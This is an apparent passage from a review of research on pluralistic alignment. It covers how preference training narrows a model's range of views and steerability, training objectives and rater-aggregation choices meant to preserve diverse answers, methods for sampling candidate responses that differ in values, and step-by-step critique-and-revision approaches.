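DPO training on GPT-4.1 mini caused nearly complete default collapse at every strength tested, but its effect on steerability varied. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta = 20$. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still take the other side on request, as long as training is mild.

The results from reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The share of questions on which Llama-3.1 chose the trained side rose from 52% at $\beta = 5$ to 92% at $\beta = 1000$. Steerability in the written answers fell in every run, but it fell furthest at some of the weakest settings, so stronger pressure doesn't seem to explain the loss. Length of training seems to have mattered more. The multiple-choice scores also compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and after reinforcement learning most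 copies gave those two letters less than 40% of the total probability. At $\beta = 10$ the two letters received only 13%, so those scores are based on a small part of the total probability.

### When the raters disagree

Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on mixed preferences. In the 55/45 version, the majority side won on 55% of the training questions. The worked example predicts a reward gap of 0.20, but these models learned median gaps of 0.01 or less. The short training is probably one reason, since each model was trained for six or seven steps on about 220 to 250 comparisons. Even the models trained on unanimous preferences learned gaps of only 0.08 to 0.50.

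The formula depends on $\beta$ times the gap, so a $\beta$ of 1000 is less extreme here than it sounds. At that setting, the model favored the majority side on 92% of questions after unanimous training, 93% after 75/25 training and 70% after 55/45 training. A dissenting quarter of the raters therefore made no visible difference. The 70% is a share of questions, so the 55/45 result is less balanced than it looks. On the remaining 30%, the model preferred the minority's option, possibly just as strongly, and someone who asked one of those questions repeatedly might still get the same answer every time.

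### Can't or won't

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take a side might be unable to tell which answer fits the instruction, or it might be able to tell but give its own answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they showed the model a principle and two responses, and asked which response matched the principle. They stressed in the prompt that the question wasn't about the model's own preference.

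Recognition and steerability fell together. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the right response. On a smaller set, it recognized the right response but didn't choose it when told to. The researchers conclude that steerability fell mostly because the model became less able to recognize the right response.

In an attempted repair, training the collapsed Llama-3.1 copies on recognition questions alone raised recognition from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%. The copies mostly still defaulted to the side they had been trained on, but one chose that side on only 35% of questions after the repair and another on 74%. In a third copy, only about a fifth of the written answers were usable.

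The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. Models that fail the recognition test may also still understand both sides. The test uses new questions but, like the training, asks the model to choose between two options, so a strong habit of picking one side's option could make it fail. The collapsed models could still argue for the other side in prose, and a small number of training steps restored their scores, which suggests that the original training had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

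A second experiment supports this doubt. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 towards the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on political questions from Pew surveys. The model got worse at following each side's views, with steerability falling from 46% to 31%, but better at telling the sides apart, with recognition rising from 13% to 33%. Even before this training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions. Recognition training raised steerability to 66%, compared with the original 46%.

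All of these training signals are artificial. Developers normally train on many kinds of questions with several aims at once, whereas these copies were trained on well over a thousand examples that all favored the same side on a single value. Dierking and colleagues say that the set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models. The experiments show that one-sided preference data can cause these losses, but not how large the losses are in a commercial chatbot. Each setting was run only once, so it is unclear how much the numbers would change in a repeat run.

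### Fewer views or better answers

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) reexamined reports that models give less varied answers to open-ended questions after alignment. They attributed most of the apparent drop to two changes. Alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful responses, which had counted as diversity. It also makes responses longer, so that one response covers what several samples from the starting model had said separately. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism. They found the same changes when they used prompts instead of training to align a model.

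Suppose a starting model writes 50 responses about the death penalty. Forty of them each argue for one of six views, and the other ten wander off topic. After training, the model writes 50 similar overviews that each set out all six views. Almost any measure that compares responses with each other would show a collapse in diversity, even though no view has been lost and the off-topic responses are gone. If the 50 overviews all set out the same two views instead, the measure would show much the same collapse, but four views would have been lost.

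An experiment could tell these cases apart by counting the views that responses represent. Researchers would sample 50 responses to a contested question from a model before preference training and 50 after, and have people discard those that don't answer the question. People who hold each view would then judge which responses represent it. If Lake and colleagues are right, the trained model's responses should together represent nearly all the views found in the original model's remaining responses, and each response should represent more of them. If training removes views, some will be missing from all 50 of the trained model's responses. Researchers could then ask the trained model for a missing view directly, to see whether it has only stopped offering that view or can no longer state it well.

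No study described so far does all of this. Single responses covered well under half of the views in OvertonBench, so any merging is far from complete. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test the models before alignment, when coverage may have been even lower. Dierking and colleagues compared models before and after training, but they asked for the model's own view in a few sentences, which leaves little room for an overview.

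Both accounts could be true of the same model, one for its reasons and the other for its stances. The medical models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually discussed values on both sides of a dilemma but recommended the same option nearly every time. Even if merged overviews preserve every view, they are less useful in candidate sets than separate answers.

### Objectives that keep more than one answer

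If the narrowing comes from the objective, changing the objective should reduce it. Researchers have tried at least four approaches, which differ in what they train the model to preserve. The 55/45 example shows how each works.

**Stance-distribution matching.** Dierking and colleagues let the developer state how often each perspective should appear. Let $p(s)$ be the share of the model's responses that express perspective $s$, and $q(s)$ the target share. They add a second penalty to the usual objective:

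$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A smaller $\eta$ holds the model closer to the target. If $p_R$ is the distribution that ordinary training would produce, the best solution is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}.$$

In the example with $\beta = 25$, ordinary training gives A 99% of the responses. With an even target and $\eta = 1$, A's share falls to about 55% and stays there no matter how large $\beta$ becomes. Within each perspective, training still favors the responses with the highest reward, so in theory the model keeps the best arguments on each side.

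The practical version is looser. A judge model rates each response from 1 to 7 between two poles, and the method pools the ratings from all relevant questions before comparing them with the target. A model could meet the target by always arguing for A on half of the questions and for B on the other half. Such a model would be of little use for generating candidate sets, which need variety on each question.

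Dierking and colleagues tried the method on a small Llama model in two runs, each of which rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another. The rewarded pole came to dominate as usual, reaching 97% and 91% of the default probability. On the dimension with a target, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other, where zero is a perfect match. Much of the second improvement came from fewer neutral answers, because the target gave them no weight. A developer who wants balanced overviews would have to choose a different target.

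**Diverse Preference Learning.** Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for doing two jobs with one setting. It keeps responses close to what the starting model would write, and it also keeps them varied. They split it into two terms, each with its own weight:

$$\text{average reward} + \alpha H(\pi) - \lambda H(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, which is high when they are varied. $H(\pi, \pi_0)$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the starting model would find the responses improbable. (Slocum and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, its probability after training satisfies

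$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\lambda/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha = \lambda$, this is ordinary preference training. If both are 0.1 and the answers start out equally likely, the 55% answer gets 88%, as before. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers its share to about 73%, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gets exactly 55%.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general chat preferences and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. At a given level of quality, their method gave more diverse responses than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. This comparison matters because developers can raise the temperature without retraining. In six of the pairings, the method also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best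 results came from values well below the one that reproduces the raters' split.

One reason may be that the raters' split contains mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in this dataset, probably largely from random error. A model that reproduces the split reproduces the errors too. The minority's choices are worth keeping on contested questions but often not on questions with a bad answer, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

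**Pairwise calibrated rewards.** Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several. Each reward model $j$ has a weight $a_j$, and the weights add up to 1. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first one should match the share of people who do:

$$\hat p(y_1, y_2) = \sum_j a_j \,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)] \approx p^*(y_1, y_2)$$

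where the bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, reward models with a total weight of 0.55 would prefer A and the others would prefer B. A developer then trains a separate language model on each reward. Each of these may collapse onto one answer, but picking among them according to their weights still gives A 55% of the time.

The method requires several raters per comparison but no information about their identities or groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the average squared error down to $\varepsilon$. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

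On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models already matched the raters' votes better than any single reward that always picks one answer, and the gains leveled off at around six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat. An ordinary reward model can express a 55/45 split through a gap of 0.20 between its scores, and the comparison doesn't show whether the set would predict votes better than those probabilities do. The researchers measured variety by having the reward models rank existing responses, without training a language model on each. They caution that matching the raters may be wrong for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A developer who wants one model to show several views would have to combine the outputs, and the researchers suggest presenting them side by side.

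**Spectrum Tuning.** Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrum Tuning*, change the training examples. Their data, as Dierking and colleagues describe them, show a model a few of one person's answers and ask it to imitate that person. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning suits this kind of data because of what its loss rewards. For a context $c$ and answers $y$ that occur with probability $p(y \mid c)$, the loss is

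$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c) \ln \pi(y \mid c),$$

and it is smallest when $\pi(y \mid c) = p(y \mid c)$. If 55 of 100 examples in the same context give answer A, the model learns to give A 55% of the time. Dierking and colleagues used the same kind of loss in their one-sided experiments and got a complete collapse, because every example there gave the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning preserves whatever mix the examples contain.

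Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also compared released models with the versions trained only to predict text, and found the released models less steerable across a broad set of tasks. This complements the artificial experiments because it covers models that developers actually published, but it can't show which part of their training made them less steerable.

None of the four objectives asks a single response to cover several views, which requires a reward for coverage.

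### Who rates, and how

Developers also make choices before they apply any training objective, such as whom to ask for ratings and what to do when raters disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time.

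Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But people in the same group also disagreed a good deal, so a group's ratings do not reflect a single shared view. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, every group scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

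The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives made responses more emotionally aware, as did training on ratings from White rather than Black raters. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. In each case, the group whose ratings produced the less toxic or more emotionally aware model had judged the original responses more harshly, so harsher ratings may simply change a model more.

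The handling of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with the untrained model.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater, picked by position | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

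The amount of data probably explains part of this, since requiring full agreement leaves only about one response in seven. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging also produces a single rating per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects how strongly the dissenters objected.

The rating scale mattered less. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. The two-point version left out all neutral ratings, so it too had less data. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. This comparison used one implementation of each method on one dataset, so it is weak evidence about how GRPO would perform with a reward designed for coverage.

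Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, and their results support this for toxicity, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. They didn't count the views in the models' responses, so their results don't show that a model trained on every rating expresses more views. All the rated responses came from one older model, Wizard-Vicuna-7B, so the raters could disagree only about what that model had written.

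## Sampling candidate answers that differ in values

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (revised February 2026), Zhang and colleagues tried to get more opinions into preference data by changing the candidate answers but not the training methods. They compared models' usual answers with the answers people prefer, tested a different way of writing candidates, and used that method to build a dataset called Community Alignment.

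### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each country's sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The prompts were everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece.

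The researchers mostly classified the responses on two value dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics like God, abortion and national pride. The first dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security, with little trust in outsiders) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity, environmental protection and a say in decisions).

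For each prompt, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. Most people's average scores across prompts were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The countries differed little from each other, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the everyday, non-political prompts.

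They then had 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same prompts 20 times each. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' average scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models' scores were somewhat more spread out, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

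The 41% doesn't measure how often people would be happy with a model's answer, and the method probably exaggerates the gap. The judge almost never declared a tie, so an answer slightly more secular than the balanced response scored 1, the same as a strongly secular one. People could pick the balanced response and score 0.5, so their averages would be less extreme.

The main analysis also leaves out all cases where someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default answer usually had secular-rational or self-expression values, so that side had two of the four options. With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.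 Many people evidently want answers that models rarely give, but Americans chose an ordinary model answer most of the time.

### Writing the candidates together

With temperature sampling, the probability of a set of four responses to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x)\,\pi(y_4 \mid x).$$

Each response depends only on the prompt. In negatively correlated sampling, including one type of response makes a similar one less likely. Zhang and colleagues implement this with a single request:

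1. They instruct the model to write four responses that represent diverse values, with a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes the first response.
3. It writes the second as a continuation of the same text, so the probability of each word depends on the first response as well as on the instruction. The third and fourth follow in the same way.
4. The researchers split the text at the markers, and the rater sees four separate responses.

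The probability of the set is now

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} \pi(y_i \mid x', y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where $x'$ is the prompt with the added instruction. The idea is close to Hayati and colleagues' step-by-step recall, which also puts earlier opinions into the prompt for later ones, but it works for any user request and doesn't need a statement to agree or disagree with.

One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent responses from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one suggested working on the task for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. These two responses express different attitudes to work, so a rater's choice between them would reveal something about the rater's own attitude.

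On the 60 survey prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, averaged over the models. For survival values it rose from 30% to 53%. Neither dimension appears in the instruction, and coverage of the opposite values didn't fall.

Avoiding repetition can't explain the whole increase. Suppose a model gives a traditional response 4% of the time. If responses were independent, $1 - 0.96^4$, or about 15%, of sets of four would include at least one traditional response. If the model never put two traditional responses in the same set, this share would rise only to $4 \times 4\%$, or 16%. Allowing for prompts that differ in how often they get a traditional response raises the maximum to about 22%. The instruction must therefore also have made traditional responses much more common. This improves coverage, although 40% of the sets still had no traditional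 response, but it also means the method depends on how the model interprets "diverse values."

### What models learned from each kind of set

Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, the source of most OvertonBench questions, to test whether better candidate sets lead to better training. PRISM's 1,500 participants often talked to chatbots about their values and recorded which responses they preferred. The responses to each participant's first message came from a pool of 21 models, an older set than the 21 in the survey. PRISM was the most diverse open preference dataset available, so dull questions would be an unlikely reason for any failure to learn from its responses.

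The researchers kept the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the candidate sets:

- four independent responses from Llama-3.3-70B
- the original PRISM responses from the pool of 21 models
- four responses that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together

The preference labels came from a GPT-4o judge instead of the human preferences. The judge picked the response in each set that best expressed one of the four values, for example the most traditional one, and the other three responses counted as rejected. This imitates a rater who always prefers the same value.

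They used these choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. Prompt steering puts ten of the rater's past choices into the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, with the last two starting from the fine-tuned model. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the method made no difference on the target value.

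These are the win rates averaged over both models and the three methods that change parameters:

| Target value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 61% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. That fits three of the four values, but for secular-rational values the individual win rates were only 55% to 70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. For all four values, candidates that one model wrote together were more useful than independent responses from 21 models.

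Prompt steering improved much less. With the candidates written together, it reached 77% and 86% for self-expression, but stayed between 43% and 59% for the other three values. It did worse with these candidates (43%) than with those from 21 models (49%) when the 8-billion-parameter model was steered towards survival values. So the paper's claim that every method improved for every value isn't quite right.

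The GRPO comparison is also uneven. Models trained on independent responses tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For survival values, the penalty was four to eight times as high for the independent responses as for those written together. The unequal penalties could explain part of the difference, but not the DPO results, which show the same pattern with equal penalties in all but one setting. In that setting, the model otherwise produced counting sequences such as "1, 2, 3".

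### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns, chose among four responses at each turn, and explained 44% of their choices in their own words. In Community Alignment, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of the 27,172 comparisons in PRISM.

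The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, or about 2.6 comparisons per conversation. A "comparison" therefore seems to be one choice from a set of four. Each choice can yield three preference pairs, so the dataset could yield about 700,000 pairs.

In the first turn, Llama-3.3-70B wrote three responses together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together. The instruction also prohibited opening phrases like "As a X" or "From Y perspective". This was sensible because some earlier responses had announced their values. For example, one response to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity".

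At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so a difference between two people's choices could come from the prompts or from the people.

The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. In the US sample, 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education, and 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics. They tried to balance education too but couldn't recruit enough people.

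### Different values and actual views

Zhang and colleagues use one judge both to label the training data and to score the results. This sounds circular, but they argue that the experiment tests whether a model can learn a given rater's preferences from a given set of candidates. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that the judge agreed with human labels only 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. A model that fails to learn this judge's preferences from independent responses would probably also fail to learn a person's.

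The improvement is weaker evidence, because a trained model could win by learning phrases the judge associates with a value. When the researchers asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, a model trained with DPO on independent responses gave a long overview of both sides. Another model, trained towards secular-rational values on responses that were written together, opened with "From a Scientific Standpoint", called the superiority of organic food a "myth" and said that genetic modification had been happening in the wild for millions of years. The judge may well have rated this answer as very secular and rational, though many people with secular values would find it a caricature.

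Nobody asked people with traditional or survival values whether the responses on their side stated their views well. The annotators of Community Alignment did choose among such responses, but they had to pick one of four even if they found none convincing, so their choices show only which response they liked best. Adding the option "none of these represents me" would give a rough measure of how often all four fall short. Showing raters some answers written by people who hold the view would also help, by testing whether they choose these over the model's version.

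The dimensions are too broad to show that a set covers the acceptable answers to a particular question. In the death penalty debate, "an eye for an eye" and "only God may take a life" lead to opposite conclusions, but both have religious roots, and a judge could reasonably call both traditional. A set with only one of them would count as covering traditional values, even though a rater who believes the other would have no answer to choose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they would need to show improvement on many kinds of preference beyond these two dimensions.

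There is also less evidence on contested questions than the dataset's size suggests. The rise from 15% to 60% comes from the everyday survey prompts. The researchers excluded politics, physical and mental health, and human rights from Community Alignment's 1,146 pre-written English prompts, which they had translated into the other languages. The prompts with at least ten annotators apparently come from this group, so they can't show how people disagree about, say, the death penalty. Annotators could raise political or religious questions in the prompts they wrote themselves, and PRISM contains many such questions. A useful next test would be to write four candidates together for each of the 60 questions in OvertonBench and ask its participants whether any of the four represents their view.

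More variety isn't always better either, because a set of four answers that includes two views nobody holds wastes half its places. Asking for different responses doesn't guarantee different stances, as the drifting responses in *Hidden Consensus* showed, and it can produce answers that are too different. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more diverse than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

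### Asking for answers with probabilities

A related technique asks a model to attach a probability to each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from a different explanation of why models repeat themselves. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of the Community Alignment paper.) They argue that raters prefer text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. They model the reward as

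$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\alpha$ measures the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this into the solution for preference training gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the starting model. Suppose two answers are equally good and the starting model gives them 60% and 40%. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and training raises the first answer to 69%. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, the exponent is 11 and the first answer gets about 99%. A majority among raters isn't needed for this kind of narrowing. Even if raters split evenly over the death penalty, training would favor whichever answer sounded more familiar.

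To check for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses were rated equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more typical and more helpful, so some of the effect may not be a bias.

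The researchers' remedy is to ask the model for several responses, such as five, sampled from the full range of possible responses, and to ask for the probability of each. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets closer to the range of jokes in the model's initial training data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average of ten attempts was close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

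In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Much of this gain can come from asking for several responses at once. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems and stories, the plain list did little better than separate requests, and adding probabilities helped more.

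*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions, and its results were less favorable. Among GPT-4o's first 100 answers, coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. For a small Llama model, coverage was 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The paper concludes that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as the plain request or worse.

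Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used Verbalized Sampling to generate training data. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions with each method, then fine-tuned small models on these questions and another model's worked answers. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists, and 36.1% to 37.5% with versions of Verbalized Sampling. This suggests that more varied examples can make better training data. But maths questions have correct answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would find more of their opinions in the data.

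None of their tasks used contested questions. The closest task simulated people deciding whether to donate to a charity, and the technique made the distribution of donations more like that of real people. The stated probabilities would need careful handling on a contested question, because a model that gives an argument a probability of 0.08 is estimating how likely the argument is to appear as a response, which may be far from the share of people who believe it. Asking for improbable responses could produce either neglected views or views that nobody holds.

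### Choosing rare good answers

The methods so far change how a model writes candidates. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead change which of the independent samples become preference pairs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, places Verbalized Sampling at the writing stage and DivPO at the later selection stage.

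Standard practice is to pair the response with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. DivPO sorts the responses into a good group and a bad group, then chooses the rarest good response and rejects the most common bad one. A setting $\rho$ determines the size of the groups. If the highest reward in the pool is $r_{\max}$ and the lowest is $r_{\min}$, the good group contains the responses with

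$$r \ge r_{\max} - \rho\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

and the bad group those with

$$r \le r_{\min} + \rho\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

Suppose a model writes six responses about the death penalty. Three are clear overviews with rewards of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, and one is a clear argument for retribution with a reward of 0.85. The last two are a confused overview at 0.2 and an incoherent rant at 0.25. With $\rho$ at 25%, the good group contains responses with rewards of at least 0.8, and the bad group contains those at 0.4 or below. Standard practice would choose the best overview. DivPO would choose the argument for retribution, because it is the only one of its kind, and reject the confused overview. It would leave out the rant, which is rare but bad. DPO then trains on the resulting pairs as usual.

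The researchers measured rarity in three ways: by how improbable the response was under the model, by how uncommon its words were among the other responses, and by a judge model's assessment. In one test, they asked models for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Llama-3.1-8B named more than 10% of these people Astrid. Averaged across the three attributes, 24% of its answers were unique. Standard DPO, with new responses sampled during training, reduced this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54%. In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score.

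Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO only on personas and stories, so it has no more direct support on contested questions than Verbalized Sampling does. Rarity is harder to recognize in an argument than in a first name, because a rare word may be only a new wording of a common view. The group thresholds also depend on the reward model, so a minority's answer that scores low can't be chosen, however rare it is, and might even be rejected. To protect such answers, a developer could measure rarity by viewpoint cluster and set a separate reward threshold for each cluster.

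DivPO also can't select a view that is missing from the pool. A pool of 100 responses per prompt, which the researchers sampled for the story words, is more likely to include rare views than a pool of four, but generating candidates together would probably take less compute. Zhang and colleagues list DivPO among the techniques that future work could adapt to differences in values.

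## Improving answers step by step

A supporter of the death penalty may reject an argument for it because the argument is confused or reads like a caricature. Stepwise revision is meant to fix such answers before anyone chooses between them. A model drafts an answer using any of the sampling methods already described. A critic, which can be a person, another model or the same model, points out the draft's faults, and the model rewrites it, once or several times. A rater then scores the versions. Developers can train on the last version alone, pair it with an earlier version as preference data, or keep the whole sequence, including the criticism.

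Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described an influential early version in *Constitutional AI*. They gave harmful prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, had it criticize its response in light of a written principle and then revise the response, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each prompt and an AI judge used the principles to choose between them, so the preference pairs did not compare a draft with its revision.

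### A simulated society of critics

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, replaced the written principles with comments from simulated peers. The version that Liu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 describes the simulation in more detail. It has 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, all running on the same language model. The researchers built three such societies, using two GPT-3 models and GPT-4. One round works as follows:

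1. An agent receives a question. If it has answered a similar one before, the program puts the old answer into the prompt, and the agent writes a draft.
2. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings.
3. The agent rewrites the draft in light of these comments. The program stores the new answer, which then constrains the agent's later answers.
4. Observer agents without a memory rate both versions for how well they fit "shared social values" and how engaging they are.

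The simulation ends when the product of these two ratings stops rising. Liu and colleagues turn the records into three kinds of training data. Imitation data contain a question with several answers and their ratings. Self-critic data give the model a question and an answer and train it to write the feedback. Realignment data give the model a question and a bad answer and train it to write the feedback followed by a better answer.

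They use ordinary supervised fine-tuning for the self-critic data. For the other two kinds, each training batch holds four answers to the same question, and the loss is

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of answer $i$ and $J_i$ is its fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. $M$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose $M$ is 0.1, the best answer has a rating of 6 and a loss of 2.0, and another answer has a rating of 3 and a loss of 2.1. The penalty for the second answer is 2.0 − 2.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, and it disappears once that answer's loss is 0.3 above the best answer's. The worse the rating, the less probable the answer has to become.

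Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these data. The first two columns show people's ratings of the answers from 1 to 10. The third column shows the share of situations in which the model preferred the moral action to the immoral one.

| Model | Anthropic test questions | Same questions with a bad answer in the prompt | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
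| Fine-tuned on good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 |
| Imitation data | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| Imitation and self-critic data | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 |
| All three kinds | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 |

Realignment data made the largest difference when the prompt included a bad answer. The training examples have the same format, so part of the gain may come from practice with it. The society seems to have mattered less than the revised answers. When the researchers generated the data with a single agent, the score in the first column fell only from 7.35 to 7.22, though the model did noticeably worse on a test with toxic prompts.

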